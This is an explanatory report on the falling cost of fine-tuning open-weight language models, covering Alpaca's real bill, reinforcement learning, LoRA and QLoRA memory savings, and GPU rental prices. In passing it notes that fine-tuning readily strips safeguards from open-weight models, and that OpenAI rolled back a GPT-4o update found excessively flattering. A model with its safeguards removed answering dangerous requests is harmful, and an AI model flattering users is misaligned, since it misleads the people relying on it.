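# The falling cost and skill needed to improve released AI model weights

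## What does it mean to improve released weights, and what does a quoted price include?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, have published large language models in this form. People with a copy can train it further, for example to improve its mathematics, adapt it to a neglected language or stop it refusing requests. The price of such training has drawn attention since March 2023, when *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, described turning a Meta model into a chatbot at Stanford University for less than $600. That figure covered only two of the many expenses involved, and such a price is hard to interpret without knowing who paid for the rest.

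### What the holder of a model has

A model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers that represent the strength of the connections between parts of a neural network, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). LLaMA 7B, the Meta model behind Alpaca, has about seven billion of them, and the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that they compress into a 4-gigabyte file.

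Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data and the software pipeline, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-weight" rather than the looser "open source". Without the data and pipeline, someone who has the weights cannot repeat the original training. For most purposes this hardly matters, because they can continue training from where the developer stopped.

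A developer cannot take back model weights once it has released them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it serves from its own computers, and went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can copy, modify, host and redistribute such a model without the developer's knowledge. But Tse and colleagues point out that even someone who has the weights needs substantial computing power and expertise to run the largest open-weight models, let alone train them further.

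Further training changes the published weights, often only slightly. Stanford distributed Alpaca's weights as a file of differences. Anyone who already had Meta's weights could add the differences to them to get the finished model. Some methods, such as LoRA, leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects requests paired with good answers. The model predicts each answer piece by piece, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the given answer more probable. LLaMA had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, told The Stanford Daily that fine-tuning on instructions "modifies the model to prefer completions that follow instructions".

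Reinforcement learning does without model answers. The model writes its own, something scores them, and the software makes the high-scoring ones more probable. DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out a widely copied version. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a rule checks whether the final result is correct and whether the answer has the required layout. Each answer *i* with score *r* then receives an "advantage":

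*A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores*

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, ignoring layout. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model that already answers correctly some of the time.

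Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate a great many answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version made by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Much smaller projects also use more computing for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains a nine-billion-parameter model to search the web, reports about 240 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 for reinforcement learning. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and finds that energy use in the training after pretraining is 17 times higher for reasoning models than for ordinary instruction-following ones. It attributes the difference to the generation of these trial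 answers.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, usually through supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1's reasoning into six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Alpaca was also distilled from a teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

### What a run can change

The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* mentions a price of under $600 and "similar performance" in the same sentence. Reports like this don't distinguish between outcomes that differ considerably in cost and consequences.

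A fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards, so that it uses knowledge it already had to answer requests it used to refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that have been fine-tuned to remove them. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the training data is harmless and commonly used. So when a fine-tuned model answers a dangerous question, that isn't evidence that it has gained a new ability. To show a gain, a tester would have to compare it with the base model on tasks that neither refuses.

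A training run can also change a model's style or format, which readers may mistake for greater ability. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. When tested on a smaller model, this reward made the text more readable, left the mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered the coding score. Such changes can sway human judges. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a study of training on human preferences, favoured longer answers. Against text-davinci-003, a seven-billion-parameter model won 55.1% of their comparisons and ChatGPT won only 52.9%, but the experimenters had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a similar test with automated judges and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% and the small model 44%.

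A capability gain is a measured rise in what the model can do. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition whose numerical answers can be marked right or wrong without a judge's opinion. Brief training can produce smaller gains. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports that a short round of instruction tuning raised the 65-billion-parameter model's score from 63.4% to 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects.

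Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model when a score rises. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning in its subtitle as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning", meaning that training picks out behaviour already available to the base model. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around existing capabilities. Researchers also dispute whether imitating a stronger model's answers adds any ability. For a question about access, it is more useful to define improvement as a measured rise in score, because a user benefits from an existing skill that training has brought out much as they would from a new one.

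### The full bill

The cost of a fine-tuned model is a sum:

*data + (GPU-hours × hourly price) + failed and exploratory runs + evaluation + skilled labour + running the finished model*

Headlines mostly give the second term, sometimes with the first. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* is typical. DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying 147,000 GPU-hours, including 5,000 for creating training examples, by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many published prices are even less direct. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* compares the costs of several training methods. Where a project had not published its GPU-hours, it infers them from training scripts and multiplies by a cloud company's list price, which was $2.49 per hour for an H100 processor in April 2026. At that rate, DeepSeek's hours would cost about $366,000.

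Some projects itemise their costs in more detail. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, gives a total of about $1,700, which covers $180 for calls to commercial models, 3 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. These items still belong to the first two terms. The paper puts a comparable earlier project at over $30,000.

Failed and exploratory runs are often the largest cost that a quoted price omits. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failures and comparison runs took 82.2% of all computing, or more than four GPU-hours for every one in a final run. Earlier projects had reported about half. Figures in Meta's LLaMA paper suggest a similarly large share: developing the models took around 2,638 megawatt-hours, of which the final runs of the four published sizes account for 777. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024),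 on the base model of R1, says that its costs exclude earlier research and experiments, and the table behind the $294,000 figure omits the trials that DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model with other processors. All these figures come from laboratories that were working out a method and training a model from scratch. Somebody who follows a published recipe can skip much of the experimentation, so a quoted price omits less in their case.

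Evaluation by people can cost more than a small training run. AlpacaFarm reports paying crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour, and each evaluation of a model on 805 instructions cost $242. Automated judges cut the price per thousand examples from $300 to $12 and agreed with the human majority about as often as another human did.

The price of a fine-tuning run never includes the cost of training the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1's $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the model underneath. Leaving out that cost is correct for someone who downloads the weights, since somebody else has already paid it. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) notes that other companies would not have to bear the pretraining costs again, which were 184,320 GPU-hours for the smallest model in that family. The low price of the last step therefore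 depends on how good a model others have chosen to give away.

### The sum for Alpaca

The Stanford run is more than three years old, but Taori and colleagues documented it well enough that most of its cost can be worked out. They began with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had written by hand with their labmates for *Self-Instruct*. The Self-Instruct method shows a language model eight instructions from the pool, asks it for new ones, and adds those that aren't too similar to existing ones. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 generated examples, only 54% were valid in every part, though most of the faulty ones were partly right or at least in the correct format. Taori and colleagues simplified the procedure, used the stronger text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples at just under a cent each, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on them.

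The figures below come from Taori and colleagues, The Stanford Daily and, for the base model, *LLaMA*.

| Item | Alpaca, March 2023 | Within the $600? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 52,000 generated examples, under $500 | Yes |
| Final training run | 3 hours on eight 80GB A100 processors (24 GPU-hours), under $100 | Yes |
| Failed and exploratory runs | No figure in the announcement | No |
| Evaluation | Time of the five student authors | No |
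| Skilled labour | Five PhD students and three faculty members, under two months | No |
| Running the model | Public demo, closed in less than a week | No |
| Base model | 82,432 GPU-hours | No |

Labour was probably the largest missing cost that Stanford itself paid. At the crowdworkers' rate of $21 an hour, one person working full time for a month would cost about $3,400, more than five times the advertised total, and eight people with much scarcer skills took part. The team cited the demo's running costs and weak content filters as reasons for closing it. Training the base model had taken about 3,400 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning it.

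Someone repeating the work would pay almost none of these costs. Taori and colleagues published their data and recipe, so anyone with access to LLaMA could repeat the training and pay only for the processor time. Willison's figure of $100 was right for someone in that position.

The claim about quality was weaker than the claim about price. Five student authors judged their own project, comparing answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 blind on test instructions from Self-Instruct. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, but with so few comparisons the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The students acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also reported that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003, for instance giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and that training on text-davinci-003's short answers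 had made Alpaca's answers short too.

AlpacaFarm repeated the comparison two months later with 16 paid crowdworkers and the 805 instructions. The crowdworkers preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 in 40.7% of cases, well below the 50% that would indicate a tie. Untuned LLaMA 7B scored 6.5%, so the cheap training run greatly improved how people rated the answers, though a preference test cannot distinguish better style from greater ability. A version trained on only 10,000 examples scored 44.3%, which suggests that most of the $500 spent on data brought little improvement. Hashimoto gave much of the credit to Meta's model, and told The Stanford Daily that "the base language model is still a key bottleneck".

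## How do LoRA and QLoRA fit the training of a large model onto a small machine?

Stanford trained Alpaca from LLaMA 7B on eight graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each, 640 GB in all, although LLaMA 7B takes up only about 14 GB. Ordinary training also has to keep several more numbers in GPU memory for every weight. LoRA and QLoRA remove the need for most of this extra memory, so someone with one GPU can train models that used to need a whole server.

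### What ordinary training keeps in memory

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The software first computes a gradient for each weight, a number that gives the direction and strength of that weight's effect on the error. Most trainers then use Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each weight's gradients (the momentum) and of their squares (the variance), and uses both to set the size of the next step. A single step is often too small to change a 16-bit number, so the software applies it to a second, 32-bit copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the bytes that all these values take up, and the last column applies that count to a model of seven billion parameters.

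| Value kept for each parameter | Bytes | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Second copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

The total of 112 GB is more than any one of Stanford's processors could hold, and the weights account for only an eighth of it. The total leaves out the memory needed for the intermediate results of each calculation, which depends on how much text the model processes at once.

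Published totals differ because trainers don't all keep the same values. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B at more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter, whereas the count above, at 16 bytes, would give 1,040 GB. The four-byte difference matches the 32-bit copy of the weights. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) lists that copy separately and says mixed-precision training needs it for stability. Someone who updates the 16-bit weights directly can leave it out, which brings the seven-billion-parameter model down to 84 GB. The figure of "over 100GB" in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) is closer to the 16-byte count.

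Rajbhandari and colleagues divided these values among many processors. With eight processors, each holds 14 GB of the 112 GB total. But the total stays the same, so someone still has to own or rent all eight, whereas LoRA reduces the total.

### LoRA: a small correction to a fixed matrix

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. In each layer the software multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix *W*. Full fine-tuning replaces *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* is a table of changes as large as *W* itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left *W* alone and wrote the change as the product of two much smaller matrices:

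*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the rank. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the software can add the two. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, and every row of the change is a multiple of that row. Raising the rank by 1 gives *A* another independent row, and each row of the change is then a weighted sum of *A*'s rows.

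At a low rank, LoRA can't express most of the changes that full fine-tuning could make. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task doesn't require those changes. They found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3 on their tasks, even where the full rank was 12,288.

The full change has *d* × *k* parameters, and LoRA trains only *r*(*d* + *k*). *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) gives the example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and an adapter of rank 16:

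*full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters*

*LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78%*

Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the product *BA* is zero and the model begins as an exact copy of the released one. Most software also multiplies *BA* by α/*r*, with α fixed in advance, so that changing the rank *r* requires less retuning of the other settings.

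The GPU must still hold *W*, because the software needs it both to compute the model's answer and to train the adapters. To find out how a change in an early layer would affect the error, the software works backward from the output through every later layer, multiplying by each layer's *W*. But since *W* never changes, it doesn't need a gradient, momentum, variance or 32-bit copy. Each original weight now takes 2 bytes instead of 16, and only the adapter's parameters take the full 16.

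For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning needs 268 MB. LoRA needs 34 MB for the fixed weights and 2 MB for the adapter. For a whole seven-billion-parameter model, the fixed weights take 14 GB, and an adapter of 1% of the model's size adds about 1.1 GB. Hu and colleagues reported a drop from 1.2 TB to 350 GB for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so what remained was almost exactly two bytes per parameter. (Their starting figure works out at about seven bytes, so they must have counted more sparingly than either Rajbhandari's team or Dettmers's.)

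LoRA lets a training run fit on a smaller machine, but it saves much less computing than memory. Full fine-tuning requires three equally large multiplications per matrix, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, published by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines in September 2025. One produces the layer's output, one carries the error back, and one computes the gradient of *W*. LoRA skips only the last, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computing. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 runs, each processor handled 43.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with LoRA and 32.5 without it.

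The adapter is also a small file. With rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues stored a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 in 35 MB instead of 350 GB. A user can keep the file separate and swap it for another, or add *BA* to *W* once and run the result at the same speed as the original model.

### QLoRA: the fixed weights in 4 bits

With LoRA, nearly all the remaining memory holds the model's fixed weights, which take up 130 GB for LLaMA 65B. Dettmers and colleagues cut this to about a quarter by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Earlier compression methods reduced the memory needed to run a finished model, but they failed during training.

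Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, which puts them all between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest of 16 fixed values and stores the number it divided by, known as the quantisation constant, so that it can reverse the scaling later. An unusually large weight squeezes the others in its block into a few values near zero, and keeping the blocks small limits how many weights this affects.

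The choice of the 16 values matters a lot. Weights in a trained network roughly follow a normal distribution, with many near zero and few at the extremes, so if the values were evenly spaced, the outer ones would be almost unused. Dettmers and colleagues designed a format, 4-bit NormalFloat, that spaces the values closely near zero and more widely towards the ends, so that each represents about the same number of weights. They compared formats on models of up to 13 billion parameters using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. NormalFloat averaged 27.4, compared with 29.5 for the better of two ordinary 4-bit floating-point formats and 34.3 for 4-bit integers.

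The quantisation constants take up memory too. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. In what they call double quantisation, Dettmers and colleagues compress the constants themselves to 8 bits, in blocks of 256, with one 32-bit constant per block:

*8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight*

The saving of 0.373 bits per weight comes to about 3 GB for the 65-billion-parameter model. By this arithmetic, its weights take up about 33.5 GB, which leaves some 14 GB of memory on a 48 GB processor for everything else.

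A long piece of training text can still cause a brief peak in memory use that stops the run. Paged optimisers deal with this by moving the optimiser's values into the computer's main memory when the GPU runs out of memory, and moving them back when they are needed for the update. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of speed on 65-billion-parameter models with 16 examples at a time, but left it to later work to establish when paging does slow training.

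QLoRA stores the model's weights in 4 bits but calculates in 16. When the software reaches a layer, it expands that layer's weights to 16 bits, multiplies them by the layer's input, and adds the output of the 16-bit adapter. During the backward pass, it expands the weights again to carry the error back through the layer, then updates only the adapter, leaving the stored 4-bit weights unchanged. Because the adapter learns on top of the rounded weights, it can make up for some of the rounding error.

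Dettmers and colleagues write that QLoRA preserves the performance of full 16-bit fine-tuning, but they tested this directly only on fairly small models. On one set of language tasks, a three-billion-parameter model scored 55.3 with QLoRA. With full fine-tuning it scored 54.3 in a published result and 54.9 when they repeated the test. An 11-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 with QLoRA and 62.0 in the published result for full fine-tuning. For LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters, they compared QLoRA only with 16-bit LoRA, because full fine-tuning would have needed several servers. Those models averaged 53.1 on the multiple-choice test MMLU with QLoRA and 53.0 with LoRA. This is good evidence that 4-bit storage reduces performance little, but the claim that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning on the largest models depends on whether LoRA does.

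### Guanaco and the 99.3% figure

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train the Guanaco chatbots on about 9,000 conversations from OASST1, a collection written by volunteers and other contributors. The largest chatbot, built on LLaMA 65B, took 24 hours to train on one professional 48 GB GPU, and a 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card. Alpaca had also taken 24 GPU-hours, but on larger GPUs and for a model about a ninth the size of the largest Guanaco.

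The 65-billion-parameter Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points either way. GPT-4 marked both models' answers out of ten. It gave higher marks to whichever answer came first, so Guanaco's relative score was 96.7% when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9% when its own did.

Other results in the same paper give more reason for caution. Human raters who compared answers in pairs ranked the smallest Guanaco, with seven billion parameters, third of eight systems and ChatGPT seventh. GPT-4 ranked that small model last on the same prompts. On a larger set of 953 prompts, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly higher than the largest Guanaco. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that chatbot benchmarks of the time were "not trustworthy" for measuring performance.

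Training on these conversations lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 62.2%. Training on a different dataset, FLAN v2, raised it to 63.9%, but the resulting model reached only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark. Guanaco showed that one GPU could turn a large base model into a chatbot whose answers people liked, but its MMLU score doesn't suggest that the model became more capable or that a day's training had closed the gap with ChatGPT.

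### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Researchers have disagreed about how much worse LoRA performs than full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found no loss on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 91.3 with LoRA and 91.1 with full fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only 4.7 million parameters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared the methods on harder material and found a clear gap in continued pretraining, where the model reads a very large body of new text. Full fine-tuning was more accurate and learned more from each example when the text was up to 20 billion tokens of code or nearly 15 billion of mathematics. With instruction data of 73 and 103 million tokens, higher ranks closed most of the gap. LoRA also damaged the model's other abilities less, which can matter more to a user than a small gain in accuracy.

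Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines attributed much of the disagreement to the amount of training data. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning datasets, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) for each. High-rank LoRA then improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but later fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept improving after that, but needed more training for the same progress.

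An adapter's parameter count gives a rough limit on how much it can store. Earlier research that Schulman and colleagues cite found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so a rank-4 adapter could store about 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million.

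Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, repeated the comparison on writing up clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind full fine-tuning, while ranks 8 and above still matched it. The answers were about 1,000 tokens each, or about 30 million in total. For that much data and a model of Llama's size, the rule would put the limit between ranks 4 and 8. Both numbers in the rule are crude, so its agreement with Baseten's result may be partly luck.

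LoRA's results also depend on which matrices get adapters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which govern how a model relates words to one another, and many later projects copied this. Dettmers and colleagues couldn't match full fine-tuning that way on large models, so they put adapters on every layer. Schulman and colleagues found that the MLP layers, the other large group of matrices, matter most. Adapters with 0.24 billion parameters on these layers did better than adapters with 0.25 billion on attention alone. Some of LoRA's poor results in older comparisons may therefore come from the default of adapting only attention.

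Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at a learning rate about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In an independent replication with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found about the same ratio and confirmed that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when there is little data.

A poor choice of learning rate can noticeably worsen results. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to sort safe prompts from unsafe ones, 15 times with each method, at rates chosen in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But both methods worked best at a quarter of the chosen rate. On the validation data, the higher rate lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points, more than the gap between the methods, and full fine-tuning's by 0.2. A beginner who copies a rate from a full fine-tuning recipe could easily conclude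 that LoRA doesn't work. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of the company's free training software, now explains how to reproduce the Thinking Machines results.

In some of Schulman and colleagues' runs, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. A batch is the group of examples that the software processes before each update. Both methods did best with small batches anyway, so someone with one GPU loses little by keeping batches small.

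Reinforcement learning suits LoRA particularly well. Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, within the noise of such runs. They saw the same pattern with an 8B Qwen3 model on a larger, harder dataset, and on held-out problems from the AIME competition.

Schulman and colleagues explain this by the small amount of information in each score. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from every token of the example answer. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a whole answer, perhaps thousands of tokens long, receives a single score, which conveys about one bit. Their run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the adapter had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 adapter has about ten times that many parameters. By the same estimate, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained on 5.3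 million answers, absorbed at most 5.3 million bits. They predict that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's result, but they haven't tried it.

Later research broadly fits this explanation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a LoRA variant that can compress what the model learns from reinforcement learning to as little as one trainable number. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how many independent patterns the adapters actually used. The number fell during reinforcement learning at every learning rate tested, while in supervised fine-tuning, increases in the number accompanied better results at moderate learning rates. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* is more cautious, reporting that LoRA has matched full fine-tuning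 "in certain cases" and that researchers understand its behaviour in reinforcement learning less well than in supervised training. A tiny adapter also doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate the trial answers, since the whole model still has to run.

### How small the machine can be

Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, publishes figures for how much GPU memory its users need. The table lists some of these figures and adds the memory needed for full fine-tuning, at 16 bytes per parameter.

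| Parameters | Full fine-tuning (calculated) | LoRA, 16-bit | QLoRA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 48 GB | 8 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 22 GB | 6 GB |
| 14 billion | 224 GB | 33 GB | 8.5 GB |
| 32 billion | 512 GB | 76 GB | 26 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 164 GB | 41 GB |
| 405 billion | 6,480 GB | 950 GB | 237 GB |

Unsloth describes its figures as absolute minimums, and some models need more. The QLoRA column is also rather uneven. It lists 26 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters, yet Dettmers and colleagues trained one with 33 billion on a 24 GB card in 2023. The figures still show roughly what kind of machine a model needs. A 24 GB gaming card has ample room to train a model with 14 billion parameters, and a single 48 GB professional card can train one with 70 billion.

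Someone with less GPU memory can also use the computer's main memory. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) notes that recent PCs and workstations can have up to 256 GB of main memory, and that it has grown faster than GPU memory. Programs such as ZeRO-Offload, a successor to ZeRO, already moved gradients and optimiser values to main memory. But moving data between the two memories slows training. Rajbhandari and colleagues said it could take up to half the training time in early systems of this kind.

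With LoRA, the fixed weights can stay in main memory, and the GPU doesn't have to send them back because they never change. In August 2026 the developer of Soup, a free fine-tuning program, described this technique on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Soup keeps the model in main memory and copies one layer at a time to the GPU, fetching the next while the GPU works on the current one. In the developer's test, an ordinary laptop with a 4 GB graphics card trained Llama 3.1 8B in 4-bit form at 119.6 tokens a second. Memory use peaked at 3.32 GB.

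The developer measured the slowdown only on a model with half a billion parameters, the one size that allowed a reliable comparison on that card. Training was 1.43 times faster when the whole model stayed on the GPU. The slowdown for the eight-billion-parameter model can't be inferred from that result. On Soup's page, the developer claims 2.93 times the speed of an established offloading system on the same laptop, with about a tenth of the memory. All these measurements come from the developer, who still labels the feature as beta.

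At 119.6 tokens a second, a million tokens take about 2.3 hours, so training on a small dataset takes an evening or a night. One pass through the 73 million tokens of instruction data in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* would take a week, and one pass through its 20 billion tokens of code would take more than five years. Streaming also shifts the memory limit to main memory. The developer says the eight-billion-parameter model needs at least about 16 GB of it, and didn't try a 14-billion-parameter model because its weights needed about 7.5 GB and the laptop could reserve only 7.12 GB for them.

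Mistakes in such software are easy to miss. If the error signal fails to reach the lower layers, the upper ones keep learning and the loss still falls, so the run looks normal. The developer therefore checked that streamed and ordinary runs gave identical outputs, and in the process found a fault in another widely used library that had altered results without warning.

### What still fills memory

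LoRA and QLoRA do little to reduce the memory needed for activations, the intermediate results that the software stores while computing the model's output and reuses when computing gradients. Activations take more memory as the text gets longer and as the number of examples in a batch grows. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 60 GB for activations when trained on batches of 32 examples of roughly 1,000 tokens each. Its weights, gradients and optimiser values take 24 GB.

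Gradient checkpointing reduces activation memory by discarding most activations and computing them again when needed. In the same example, it cut memory use from 60 GB to about 8 GB but required about a third more computation. Dettmers and colleagues measured the effect when training a seven-billion-parameter model with QLoRA, one example at a time. Checkpointing cut the memory for the gradients of the adapters' inputs from 567 MB to 18 MB. The adapters' parameters took 26 MB and the 4-bit model about 5,000 MB. Shrinking the adapters would have saved almost no memory, so the researchers could put them on every layer.

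Large batches are the easier problem to avoid. Unsloth says they are a common reason its users run out of memory and advises batches of one to three examples. The software can also add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the adapter, which takes more time but little more memory.

Long texts are harder to fit because a single example may already be too big. Activations grow roughly in proportion to length, so those for one text of 8,192 tokens take about as much memory as those for eight texts of 1,024. Reasoning models need such lengths because they write out long chains of steps. Schulman and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens to speed up their larger reinforcement learning experiments, and accepted that this would limit the model's performance. Layer streaming doesn't help here either, because the model's scores for every possible next token stay on the GPU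 and also grow with text length and batch size.

For the largest models, the weights alone are too big for a small machine. One trillion parameters at just over 4 bits each take up about 516 GB, enough to fill more than six 80 GB processors before training begins. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, but they need just as much memory because different tokens use different parts and the software must keep all of them available. Full fine-tuning at that size would take about 16 TB, or a cluster of about two hundred such processors. QLoRA reduces this to a single server with eight, which most people would have to rent.

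## What do GPU time and hosted training cost now?

The rent for such a server fell for more than two years and has risen since late 2025. Prices are usually compared using the H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. On a one-year contract it cost about $3 an hour in early 2023, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Few people who fine-tune a model sign one-year contracts, however. They rent by the hour, train on their own card or pay a company by the amount of text processed, and the prices of these options have moved differently.

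### The rent of an H100

The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing. The table shows the range of the middle half of prices per GPU-hour, taken from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. "On-demand" means rented by the hour without commitment.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – | – |
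| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | – | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

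The composite index mixes many kinds of rental and gives the largest cloud companies the most weight. It hardly moved between October 2025 and March 2026, while contract prices rose by 38%. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), this can happen because providers leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods. When demand rises, the machines sell out first and the price jumps later. A posted price may therefore be unavailable. The $2.49 list price in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* dates from April 2026, when SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s as sold out.

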